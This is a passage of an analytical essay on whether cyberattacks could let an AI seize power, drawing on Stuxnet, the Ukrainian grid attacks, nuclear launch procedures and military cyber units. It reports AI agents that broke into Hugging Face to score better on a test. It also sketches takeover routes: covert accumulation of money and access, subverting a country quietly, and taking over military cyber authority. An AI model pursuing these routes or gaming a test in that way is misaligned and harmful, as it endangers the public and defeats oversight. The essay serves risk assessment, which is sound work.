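Attackers can also cause physical disruption without touching operational technology. In 2021, criminals encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and petrol stations ran dry during the five days it was closed. Disrupting a pipeline this way is much easier than making it explode, but the owner decides when to reopen it.

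### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant used centrifuges, tubes that spin very fast to separate one kind of uranium from another. Its control system had no internet connection, so Stuxnet probably arrived on a memory stick, perhaps carried by a worker who didn't know it was infected.

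The best early estimate of the damage comes from Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, who used reports by international inspectors. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. That was a little over a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. (Saxe told ChinaTalk from memory that Stuxnet disabled "a couple hundred", which is much too low if this estimate is right.)

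The link between Stuxnet and the centrifuge failures is an inference, though a good one. The program contained a normal motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, which matches the Iranian centrifuges. It commanded the motors to speed up to 1,410 hertz, about the speed at which the aluminium rotors would fly apart. After 15 minutes it stopped, then waited about 27 days before slowing the motors down. It also switched off the warnings that would have alerted operators. However, up to 10 per cent of centrifuges of this type broke each year anyway. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose while Iran was replacing the broken centrifuges, although it stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce.

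The preparation took years. Symantec, a security company, found an older version that was in development as early as November 2005 and in circulation by November 2007. This version closed valves to damage the rotors by overpressure, instead of changing the motors' speed. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the German security specialist Ralph Langner found that it was much more complex than the later version. If development began in 2005, about four years passed before Iran replaced the 1,000 centrifuges.

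Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the Iranian programme back by more than two years, according to Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*. He thinks its makers could have caused a catastrophe but preferred to wear the centrifuges out slowly and baffle Iran's engineers, and that destroying every working centrifuge at once would have delayed Iran less. Albright and colleagues say only that Stuxnet may have set Iran back "at least temporarily". The two-year figure is hard to check because nobody knows how fast Iran would have progressed without Stuxnet.

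An AI could probably write such a program much faster, but getting the information needed to write it might still be slow. Stuxnet checked for two particular makes of equipment before it attacked. If Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's developers knew which makes the plant used when even the international inspectors did not. An AI might steal such details from a supplier's computers, but if nobody had put them on a computer, it would need a person inside the plant.

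### The attack on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power outage. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016) reports that the hackers emailed infected documents to office staff, stole passwords, and used the companies' own remote connections to reach the control network. They had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, learning how three different control systems worked.

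The intruders then used the operators' own software to open circuit breakers, the switches that connect substations to the grid. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert based on interviews with the companies' staff, reports that several people did this remotely and that the three attacks began within 30 minutes of each other.

The attackers also tried to slow the repair. They locked operators out of their workstations, wiped computers, and ruined the devices that carry commands to the substations. At one or more companies, they scheduled a cut to the backup power for the company's own buildings and jammed its call centre with thousands of calls.

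Staff in Ukraine got the power back quickly by abandoning the computers and switching to manual operation. According to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, workers had to intervene at the site. One company restored its substations after three hours, while NDTV reported a six-hour outage at another. Two months later, all three companies were still running with restrictions.

E-ISAC and SANS counted at least 27 substations and suspected there were more, while CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) gives over 50 and traces the groundwork to May 2014. The attack came more than six years before Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022, though Saxe placed it "right after the invasion".

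E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the attack reached few of the country's consumers and didn't last long. A second attack, in December 2016, cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) describes the malicious program behind it, which could send commands to the grid's equipment without a person at the controls. Later research suggests that the attackers also meant to disable protective devices, so that restoring the power would damage machinery, but that this part failed.

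### Many blackouts or one long one

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid fell far short of a decisive blackout. The United States has roughly 160 million electricity customers. Cutting them all off for a month would affect about 700 times as many customers as the Ukrainian attack did, for 120 times as long as its six-hour outage. The total loss of service would be about 85,000 times as large.

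AI would help an attacker much more to cut power to more customers than to make the outage last longer. Saxe asks what would have happened if Russia had carried out the same attack in a hundred places at once during an invasion. At 225,000 customers each, 22.5 million would have lost power. People needed months to study three companies, but a swarm of AI agents could assign a separate group to each of a hundred companies. This is probably the best argument for P3.

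The outages wouldn't necessarily be longer, however, because each company has its own workers, so a hundred companies can send crews to their substations at the same time. Once the crews are running the grid by hand, the attacker can't reach the breakers, at least until the company reconnects its computers. Repairs would slow down if the crews' phones stopped working too, or if a company had automated so much that few employees still knew how to operate the grid manually.

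Even a grid that has collapsed completely can recover quickly if its equipment is intact. In April 2025, a technical failure cut power to nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and operators restored almost all of it by the next morning.

To cause a blackout lasting months, an attacker would have to destroy equipment that is hard to replace, such as large transformers. These can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Manufacturers build them to order, and delivery often takes two years or more. If an attacker ruined dozens at once, there might not be enough spares. But transformers have protective devices that disconnect them before they burn out. The attacker would have to defeat those devices at one site after another, and no hacker is publicly known to have destroyed a large transformer this way.

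### AI on a simulated industrial network

Cooling Tower, the second AISI range that Mythos Preview completed, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both failed to finish it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that both models got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before the control system. UK AISI cautioned that the first version's failure didn't necessarily show it was bad at attacking such systems. In May 2026, AISI reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

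That was fast progress, and an AI can now get from an office network to simulated industrial controls without help. But the range was as undefended as The Last Ones, and a simulation can't show whether a real pump would break, or whether a worker would notice the noise and turn the pump off.

The seven failures matter more in a real plant than on a range. An AI that tried the same attack at 100 plants and succeeded at 30 would leave traces at the other 70, and their owners could warn everyone else. It could avoid these warnings by attacking all the plants at once, but then it couldn't use what it learned at one plant to improve its attack on the next.

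### What former officials fear

In February 2026, Axios asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like (*Future of Cybersecurity*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, gave the most alarming answer. He compared it to "several nuclear bombs being used to totally paralyze another country", and worried that AI could disable backup systems as well. There is a precedent for attacking backups, since the hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid also targeted backup power. But that attack did nothing like the damage of a nuclear bomb, because the power could be switched back on by hand.

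Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expected something narrower. He thought an attack might black out a major city or several cities in the Midwest, or hit communications, health care or transport. He didn't expect it to hit all of them, because it would make no sense to use up the best attack tools on everything. That argument is sound for a government with a few valuable exploits, but weaker for an AI that can keep finding new ones with little effort.

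Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, worried about someone telling an AI to find vulnerable hospitals and knock them offline. Criminals already do this without much help. The same newsletter reports that the University of Mississippi's hospital system had just closed all its clinics after a ransomware attack. Jen Easterly, former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, expected attackers to feed misleading data to automated systems, which would then do harm while working exactly as designed. Such an attacker wouldn't need to break the safety equipment.

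Axios' *The Big One* reports that Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure an attack on an unprecedented scale would come, perhaps in one year or perhaps in five. The seven were thinking mainly of hostile states, criminals and accidents, and none described an AI using a blackout to take power.

The experts in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* (late 2025) were calmer. John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI pointed out that even NotPetya didn't change the world, and that very large attacks usually cost only hundreds of millions of dollars. He also thought breaking into critical infrastructure took so much skill that an AI able to do it would be close to human-level general intelligence. Schneier said he wasn't worried yet, because the results of early attempts to have an AI break into a network by itself "aren't great".

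The part about skill is now much less convincing, because within a year models had finished AISI's ranges and broken into Hugging Face. Halstead's argument from past damage holds up better because it doesn't depend on how good the models are. Thousands of skilled people have been attacking networks for decades, and none of them has caused a lasting national blackout. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that a technology this new has no record of past cases, so we may feel safer than we are. She is right that the record can't rule out something worse, but it is still useful evidence about power stations, which have changed much less than the attackers.

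### Accidents

Vardi told CBS News that his "big worry" was an industrial disaster caused by an out-of-control AI. He thinks the AI wouldn't need to intend harm. For instance, someone might ask it to test a plant's security, and it might do so by breaking something. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into the company to do better on a test, which makes this easy to believe.

Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, told Axios about a similar scenario, in which a group that isn't a government loses control of its AI agents and they attack something poorly protected, such as the water or food supply.

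Causing an accident doesn't require the patient study that went into Stuxnet. An agent that sends commands it doesn't understand will usually stop a machine or trip a safety system, as the intruders in Saudi Arabia did, but with enough agents at enough plants, one of them might do something much worse. Such a disaster could kill many people, but it wouldn't help an AI that wanted to rule, because the AI couldn't choose when or where it happened.

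Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that AI agents could paralyse the internet, but he told CBS News that they might cut off one region. They could hack a power station, or steal an authorised user's password and order the station to shut down. They might also impersonate people and give false commands. Attackers did roughly this in Ukraine without AI, so it needs no new kind of attack. But a grid can often make up for the loss of one power station by drawing on others, so the agents might have to shut down several or attack the substations instead.

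### Nuclear weapons

Stealing the launch codes, as AIs often do in takeover stories, wouldn't be enough to launch a US nuclear strike. The president has to order the strike, and officers confirm the president's identity and send an encrypted order to the launch crews. The crews compare it with codes kept in a safe. For land-based missiles, crews in at least two separate bunkers normally have to turn their keys. The network that carries the orders has no internet connection.

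Much less is publicly known about other countries. Former Soviet officers have described a system called Perimeter, which was meant to allow retaliation even if the leadership was dead, but they say it left the final step to officers in a bunker.

Isolated computers can still be hacked, as happened at Natanz with Stuxnet. Governments are also replacing old nuclear equipment with systems that contain far more software. But a hacker would find it easier to prevent a nuclear launch than to cause one, because a launch needs many things to work and many people to agree. In 2010, a hardware fault at a base in Wyoming interrupted normal communication with 50 missiles for most of an hour.

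False warning is a more credible danger, because the attacker wouldn't have to imitate the president or get past the launch crews. It would have to convince the people who can already give the order that an attack is under way. Computers have come close to doing this by accident:

- In 1979, a training program that simulated a Soviet attack appeared on live screens at the American air-defence headquarters.
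- In 1980, a faulty computer chip produced warnings of Soviet missiles that didn't exist.
- In 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles.

Each time, people doubted the warning. American officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983, reported a false alarm partly because he thought a real attack would involve more than five missiles. To fool officers like these, a hacker would have to forge matching signals in two separate systems, satellites and ground radar.

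AI could make it harder for leaders to doubt reports of an attack. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, told Axios he worried about a world in which AI carries out attacks, detects them, and reports on them to the people in charge, who might come to trust it enough to "push the Big Red Button". A missile can cross the Arctic in about half an hour, so a leader would have only minutes to check the source of an AI's report. A cyberattack could also set off a nuclear crisis without targeting nuclear weapons. Nakasone pointed out that the United States might not limit its response to cyberspace. The experts tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack.

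A nuclear war would be the worst outcome in this section, but it would be a poor way for an AI to take power. It would destroy power stations, chip factories and data centres that the AI would need, and an AI that started the war with a forged warning could not control what happened next.

### Drones, cars and robots

An attacker who hacks a power grid can cut off electricity, but one who hacks a machine that moves could use it to carry things, watch people or run them over. In 2015, two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the mobile phone network and cut its transmission while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the phone company blocked the connection the researchers had used. In 2025, researchers published details of a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw let anyone within Bluetooth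 range take control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby.

Many cars can depend on one supplier for software updates, just as CrowdStrike's customers did. An AI that broke into a company that updates a million cars might compromise them all at once, and drivers could be hurt before anyone understood what was happening. But owners could stop driving those cars until the company sent out a fix.

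Armed drones would be more useful to an attacker, but armies protect them better. Iran said in 2011 that it had captured an American stealth drone by interfering with its navigation, while American officials blamed a malfunction. An attacker who takes over a drone can use only the weapons and power it already has on board, because people still have to rearm it and refuel or recharge it. An AI would need robots for that work too.

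Making robots more capable would therefore change the argument more than building more of them. If robots repaired power stations and loaded weapons, an AI could get some of the labour that P5 requires by hacking them, and repair crews like those who restored Ukraine's grid might be machines it could hack too. Today's robots can't do most of this work, but the possibility that later ones could is a reason to keep people doing some of it.

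### How much of P3 stands

| Status | Physical effect | What an attacker would need to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | A regional power cut lasting hours | A way to stop workers from restoring power by hand |
| Demonstrated | Damage to about 1,000 centrifuges at one plant | Equally detailed knowledge of many plants |
| Demonstrated | Closed clinics and a closed fuel pipeline | A way to keep them closed when the owners want to reopen |
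| Plausible | Power or water cuts in many regions at once, lasting days | Destruction of equipment that takes months to replace |
| Plausible | A deadly industrial accident that nobody intended | Control over when and where it happens |
| Plausible | A false warning that makes a nuclear crisis worse | Control over how governments respond |
| Conjecture | A blackout across a continent for months | Ways past the protective devices at a great many sites |
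| Conjecture | Nuclear weapons launched by hacking alone | Ways past every human step in the launch process |
| Conjecture | Hacked robots that keep an AI's power stations running | Robots that can do the work |

People carried out all the demonstrated attacks. AI could make the plausible ones more likely, mainly because it can prepare many attacks at once. P3 requires decisive effects. On present evidence, an AI could achieve those only by destroying a lot of equipment, at some risk to its own power supply.

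## What military cyber and information-warfare units have achieved

Governments employ tens of thousands of people to break into foreign computers, protect their own, and influence what people abroad believe. These people have years of practice, secret tools and little to fear from the police at home. If hacking were a way to rule others, they should have gained at least some of that power.

An information-warfare unit is a state body that attacks or defends networks or spreads influence for military or political ends. The record of these units is one measure of what skilled hackers can achieve. The units would also probably oppose a rogue AI, but they might develop AI for attacks, and an AI might take their tools or authority.

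### The units

US Cyber Command publishes more about itself than its rivals do. It defends military networks, attacks other countries' networks to support American forces, and sends teams abroad to look for intruders on allies' systems. Its commander also heads the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on electronic communications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

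*DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that 60,763 military and civilian staff conduct cyberspace operations across the Pentagon, including people who just keep military networks running. About 14,500 of them work in organisations aligned with Cyber Command, alongside some 6,300 contractors. U.S. Cyber Command says the teams that carry out its main missions have about 6,200 people. The command controls nearly $4 billion of the defence budget, according to its commander's *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon as a whole is seeking nearly $20.5 billion for cyberspace in fiscal year 2027, up from about $15.1 billion the year before.

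Russia publishes no such figures for Unit 74455 of the GRU, its military intelligence service. Security companies call the unit Sandworm. Mandiant's *APT44* (2024) dates it to 2009 and calls it unusual because it spies, sabotages and spreads influence, while most Russian groups specialise. The UK government's *Profile* of the GRU blames the unit for both power cuts in Ukraine, for NotPetya, and for sabotaging computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics while posing as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The United States indicted six of the unit's officers in October 2020, according to MITRE's *Sandworm Team*.

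China split its military hackers from its network defenders in April 2024. According to *A New Step in China's Military Reform* (Wuthnow, 2025), the Cyberspace Force handles attacks and electronic warfare, while the new Information Support Force runs and protects the army's networks. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2024) that the Cyberspace Force mostly collects intelligence. But Chinese hackers also prepare for war. According to a Pentagon report quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), they spent 2024 spying widely and placing the means for later attacks in the networks of the United States and its allies. China does not publish the size or budget of either force.

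North Korea's hackers mostly steal money.

Hacking skill hasn't given these units power over their own governments. Their members have the best access to everybody's computers, but politicians who can't hack can still dismiss them. Until 2024 both Chinese forces belonged to a larger one, the Strategic Support Force, which Xi Jinping abolished after eight years. Wuthnow thinks he probably did so because it had become a bureaucratic nuisance. In April 2025 President Trump dismissed the general who led both Cyber Command and the NSA, and the general left. Neither organisation was trying to resist, so these cases don't show that they couldn't have.

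### Ukraine since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the best test so far of what hackers can add to an attempt to subdue a country. Russia wanted to bring down Ukraine's government, had been attacking its networks for years, and had little reason to hold back.

Shortly before the invasion, another GRU unit, 29155, released a program that wiped data on more than 70 Ukrainian government systems. On the morning of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network, including some that served the Ukrainian military. As a side effect, operators in Germany lost their remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept running. Ukraine's government stayed in office, and its army soon had terminals for another satellite network, Starlink.

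The largest later attack came in December 2023. Ukraine's security service says Unit 74455 knocked out Kyivstar, a phone company with 24 million customers, after spending months inside its network. Some air-raid warnings failed, and people queued to buy SIM cards from other companies. Kyivstar took about eight days to restore its services.

Hackers probably helped Russia more by finding targets for its military to watch or attack. The UK government says that Unit 26165, another GRU unit, broke into private cameras near ports, railway stations and border crossings in Ukraine, Moldova and 11 NATO countries to track aid going into Ukraine. On 15 March 2022, the same unit researched civilian bomb shelters in Mariupol and Kharkiv online. The next day, Russian forces bombed the Mariupol theatre, where civilians were sheltering.

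Missiles and drones did much more damage than malicious software. By the summer of 2024 they had knocked out around 9 gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, roughly half of what the country needs on a cold winter day. Unit 74455's two attacks on the grid before the war cut power for hours. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, called the war the best natural experiment available and said the hackers had come close to succeeding but failed.

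Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, thinks that Russia's preference for conventional weapons partly supports the view that hacking offers attackers less than people used to believe, but adds that this view may undervalue years of quiet spying.

Ukraine also had unusual advantages. American teams had searched its networks for intruders before the invasion, and large technology companies helped it move government data to servers abroad. A country without this help might have done worse. Another explanation, from a Chinese defence-industry article that Wuthnow cites, is that Russia left Ukraine's civilian phone networks working because its own troops needed them. An AI would depend on its victims' networks even more than the Russian army did.

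### Caracas and Tehran

Cyber Command took part in a more successful operation in January 2026, when American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Rudd told the Senate that his staff had combined "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission, and President Trump hinted that American expertise had turned off the city's lights. If hackers did cause the blackout, they helped remove a head of state in one night. But soldiers still had to capture him and fly him out by helicopter, and his vice-president took over the government.

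General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said that cyber and space forces moved first in the 2026 war on Iran and disrupted Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. This is plausible, but it comes from one side in the war, and aircraft were bombing Iranian radars and command posts at about the same time. Rudd's June statement mentions support for the American command in the region and help with the cyber defences of Israel and other partners, but gives no measure of any effect inside Iran.

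More is known about attacks from the shorter war of June 2025. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow, which many specialists link to Israel, disrupted an Iranian state bank and took about $90 million from Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It destroyed the money by sending it to addresses that nobody can access. The bank's customers had trouble getting cash, but the attacks didn't weaken the government's control of the country.

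All of these operations supported an army or air force that was attacking at the same time. They are good evidence that hacking can make an armed force more effective, but none of them is an example of hackers working without one.

### North Korea's stolen billions

North Korea is the clearest case of hacking that produces income. Its hackers stole $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, 51 per cent more than in 2024, bringing their total to $6.75 billion, according to figures from the analysis company Chainalysis in Help Net Security's *Crypto theft in 2025* (2025). They took about 59 per cent of all the cryptocurrency stolen that year, according to Garcia's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (2025).

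About three-quarters of the cryptocurrency North Korea stole in 2025 came from one exchange, Bybit, which lost $1.5 billion. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025* calls this the largest cryptocurrency heist to date. The thieves had altered the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff thought they were approving a routine payment.

North Korea also gets its people hired as remote IT workers under false names, to earn salaries and sometimes to give its hackers access to the employers' systems. This counts as hacking alone only if the term is defined broadly.

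The thieves then need help to spend the money. The Record reports that they rely heavily on professional Chinese-language laundering services, and that they typically launder the money in portions of about $500,000, while other criminals move $1 million to $10 million at a time. In $500,000 portions, the Bybit money alone would take 3,000 transfers. Every cryptocurrency transfer leaves a public trace, so investigators can follow the money and ask exchanges to freeze it.

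Two billion dollars is perhaps 6 per cent of what North Korea's economy produces in a year. Rudd says the thefts support the country's nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. But North Korea could turn money into missiles because it already had engineers, factories and an army that obeyed its leader. Kim Jong Un already ruled North Korea before the thefts, and they haven't given him control of any other country.

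For an AI, the thefts are most relevant to P2 (keeping what it takes), because stolen money can pay for processors. At $3 an hour for each processor, $2.02 billion would rent about 77,000 of them for a year, enough to run some 5,500 copies of a model with a trillion parameters. An AI that stole as well as North Korea does would have enough money for computers, but it would still have to launder the money and pass any identity checks.

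### Rid, Gartzke and Maschmeyer on the limits of cyberwar

In 1993 John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, analysts at the research institute RAND, wrote that cyberwar was coming. American officials later spent years warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise computer attack that would cripple the country. Joshua Saxe, the former Meta security specialist, told ChinaTalk that the results have disappointed the armed forces that hoped for such effects. He also wondered why anyone had expected computer attacks to have the same effects as bombs.

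The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that no known cyberattack had been an act of war. By his definition, an act of war has to be potentially violent, serve as a means to an end, and have a political purpose. He classed what people called cyberwar as sabotage, spying or subversion, which states have always practised.

Rid's argument depends heavily on how war is defined, and an AI could do great harm without anyone calling it war. Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) bears more directly on takeover because it examines what an attacker gains once the damage is done. A blackout weakens a country only while it lasts. The attacker may gain territory if an army invades during those hours, but otherwise the victim repairs the grid, looks for the culprit and perhaps retaliates. Cyberattacks therefore mostly help states that are already strong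 enough to exploit them. By this reasoning, an AI that relied on hacking in the strict sense would be in the worst position of all, because it would have no army to send.

Lennart Maschmeyer explained in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) why cyber operations tend to do little damage. Attackers want an operation to be fast, intense and under control, but improving one of these usually makes another worse. Hackers make somebody else's system do things its designers never intended, and to do that precisely they have to study it, which takes time. If they hurry, they are more likely to alert the defenders or cause effects they didn't want. More intense effects usually require deeper access, which takes longer to get and gives defenders more chances to notice.

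The pattern roughly fits several operations covered in earlier sections:

| Operation | Speed | Intensity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Years of preparation | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced | Good at the plant, though the program later spread outside it |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | More than six months | Hours without power | Good |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Spread within hours | Over $10 billion in damage | Poor: it also hit Russian companies |
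| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | Under 13 hours to reach several groups of machines | Private code copied, little destroyed | None by the people who ran the test |

### Small gains that add up

*Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), by Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, argues that scholars like these have been looking for the wrong thing, because states rarely use hacking to win wars or to threaten one another. Networks connect states constantly, so each can keep exploiting the others' weaknesses without provoking a war. One theft of a design or a few million dollars changes little, but thousands of such thefts over ten years can shift the balance of power.

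North Korea is their best example, because its thefts have helped it withstand sanctions meant to stop its weapons programme. Their ideas also influenced Cyber Command, which now tries to disrupt its opponents every day instead of waiting for a big attack. Rudd reports more than two dozen missions in 2025 to hunt for intruders on partners' networks. His staff often publish samples of what they find so that security companies can block it.

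The two camps disagree more about which results count as strategic than about the facts. Gartzke asks whether an attack can force a government to do something, while Fischerkeller and his co-authors ask whether a campaign leaves a state richer or stronger. The record supports Gartzke on coercion, and Fischerkeller and his co-authors on gains in wealth and strength.

An AI that wanted power would therefore do better to follow the second model. It could spend years quietly collecting money, secrets and access without making threats that would provoke defenders. This is more worrying than a sudden worldwide strike because no single theft would look like an emergency. But this approach has helped states that could use what they took. A country that builds aircraft can use a stolen aircraft design, whereas an AI would have to sell the design or persuade somebody to build the aircraft for it.

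### Whether AI removes the limits

If hacking has achieved little because skilled hackers are scarce, AI could quickly help it achieve more. Saxe isn't sure that they are scarce where it matters. He guesses that Operation Aurora, in which Chinese hackers broke into Google and other American companies, took dozens of people. If that is enough, thousands of AI agents might not improve such an operation much. He expects weaker programmes to gain more, because they could use agents instead of training people for a decade.

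Rudd, however, told the Senate that his forces meet their readiness standards but are "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". Commanders who want larger budgets often say such things, but his statement suggests that even the best-funded programme has more work than its people can do.

Human approval also slows operations down. Saxe points out that attacks often wait for someone to decide whether to engage a target, and that a swarm of agents loses much of its value if every agent has to wait. To get the full benefit, a government would have to let the agents choose more of their own targets.

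AI would probably ease Maschmeyer's trade-off mainly by making operations faster. Agents can read manuals and map networks much faster than people, so they might need only days for preparation that took Unit 74455 months. Control is harder, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A rogue AI wouldn't have to obey anyone, but it would still need its operations to have the intended effects and its copies to keep working towards the same goal.

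Gartzke's objection would still apply if preparation were faster. An AI that could black out a hundred cities tomorrow would still need some way to profit from the blackout before people ended it. Saxe accounts for this by imagining hacking on a much larger scale, combined with a physical military operation. He thinks there is a substantial probability that states will achieve strategic effects this way.

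A more alarming argument is that the attacker should destroy nothing. It would leave the power and phones on so that it could listen to everyone. Then it would lock selected officials out of their accounts, forge orders in their names, and use chatbots to threaten people individually with what it knew about them. A country such as Taiwan might lose its independence before most of its citizens noticed. Governments might find such a first strike tempting because it would carry little risk, since nothing would be bombed and nobody could prove who was responsible.

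This answers Gartzke better than a blackout does, because the attacker would gain a working country instead of a damaged one. But it assumes that an attacker could stay hidden on nearly every phone and computer in the country, including those of people whose job is to find intruders. The attacker would also need a good deal of human help, because somebody has to make the arrests and some officials have to stay in their jobs and collaborate after they learn what has happened. In the usual version, the attacker is a foreign state that can send its own police and soldiers afterwards, whereas an AI acting for itself would have to recruit them.

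Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, nine that defenders do, and 48 further claims about the nature of cyber conflict, then considered how AI might change each one. He concluded that there is no single answer to which side AI would favor, because it would strengthen some of each side's advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged.

Tom Johansmeyer thinks the fear of AI hacking is a bigger problem than the threat. In RUSI's *AI and Cyber*, from early 2025, he argues that warnings about AI are repeating the history of cyberwar, with much talk of what "could" happen and little evidence that it has. He was right about the history, but his complaint about the lack of evidence is now out of date, because AI agents have broken into a real company by themselves. That intrusion did no strategic damage, so it doesn't contradict the longer record he relies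 on.

### States that build attacking AI

Cyber Command asked for $138 million for its programme on AI for cyber operations in fiscal year 2027, up from $5 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The money would pay for defence and intelligence as well as attack. For attacks, the command wants AI to help find targets, plan operations and shorten the time between the two. The request is less than 1 per cent of what the Pentagon wants to spend on cyberspace, and the command expects the programme's funding to fall to $47 million by 2030.

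Saxe expects armed forces to go further. They could take a capable model that anyone can download, such as China's GLM or Kimi, and train it to carry out cyberattacks. He imagines a government spending a few billion dollars on this, including on practice ranges with real or simulated infrastructure. He remembers similar testing for Stuxnet, whose makers tried it on actual centrifuges.

Such a model would worry people who fear a takeover because a military developer would reward it for breaking in and staying hidden, whereas commercial developers train their models to refuse many attacks. If it slipped out of control, it would already have the skills that P1 and P2 require. Schneider described a similar scenario to Saxe, in which a spy agency's model does more than its makers intended and global shipping collapses. Saxe thought it possible but worried far more about people using such models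 to do harm on purpose. NotPetya spread beyond its makers' intended target without any AI, which suggests that he may be too relaxed about accidents.

Saxe and Schneider also discussed a danger that doesn't depend on the weapon working. An official might convince a leader that AI could win a war at the press of a button, and the leader might decide to start one because of this false belief about hacking.

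### Fighting a rogue AI, and losing tools to it

The same units would help to fight a rogue AI. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that these units are poorly prepared to do so. Their paper, written at the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, calls rogue AI a blind spot in defence planning, which assumes that the enemy is a state or a group of people. An AI would have different motives and "might be impossible to deter or threaten".

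That is a problem for deterrence, but defenders have other methods. In 2020 Cyber Command disrupted Trickbot, a botnet run by criminals, by sending its machines false instructions. The operators later recovered some of their network, and Microsoft and others took further action against it. A similar attack on an AI's botnet could work even if the AI couldn't be deterred.

Gathering intelligence on an AI might be a greater difficulty. Rudd says intercepting foreigners' communications is one of his command's main sources of information on cyber threats. Human hackers talk to their colleagues, complain about their bosses and reuse their email addresses. An AI might do none of that, although OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages on a server that OpenAI controlled.

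An AI could also use the units' hacking tools. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools it had taken from the NSA, including one that exploited a flaw in Windows. Within about a month of that tool's release, the malicious program WannaCry had used it to infect more than 200,000 computers, and NotPetya used it soon after. Microsoft had released a fix before the tool became public, and most of the damage was to machines whose owners hadn't installed it.

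Stolen tools of this kind help an attacker break in, but they become less useful as people install the fixes. Authority over the units would stay useful for longer. If commanders stop approving each operation because approval is too slow, an AI could end up running attacks for a government, with staff, money and legal cover. The government would have given the AI these resources without it having to hack anything, and might find it hard to take them back if officers had come to depend on the AI.

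### What Russia's 2016 campaign changed

Influence operations are organised, often covert attempts to change what people believe or do. They can involve hacking. In 2016, the GRU's Unit 26165 broke into the Democratic Party's computers, and the stolen documents ended up online. In 2017, the GRU leaked over 21,000 emails linked to Emmanuel Macron's campaign two days before the French presidential election, which Macron won with about two-thirds of the vote.

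Most influence work doesn't require hacking. The UK government says African Initiative, a Russian-funded outlet that employs intelligence officers, published more than 18,000 articles in five languages between September 2023 and April 2025. That is about 30 a day. An AI could write 30 articles in minutes, but the number of articles doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind.

Gregory Eady and his co-authors studied part of the Russian campaign during the 2016 US election (*Nature Communications*, 2023). They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users before and around the election and worked out which posts from Russian accounts each person could have seen. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and most of the exposure was among people who were already strong Republicans. In the last month of the election campaign, an average user could see about 4 posts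 a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or votes. They studied only Twitter, and they didn't measure the effect of the stolen emails, which newspapers and television reported on for weeks. A survey of that size also couldn't rule out a very small effect, which could have mattered because fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the election. Even so, the campaign was much less powerful than many Americans feared at the time.

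### Persuasion in an experiment

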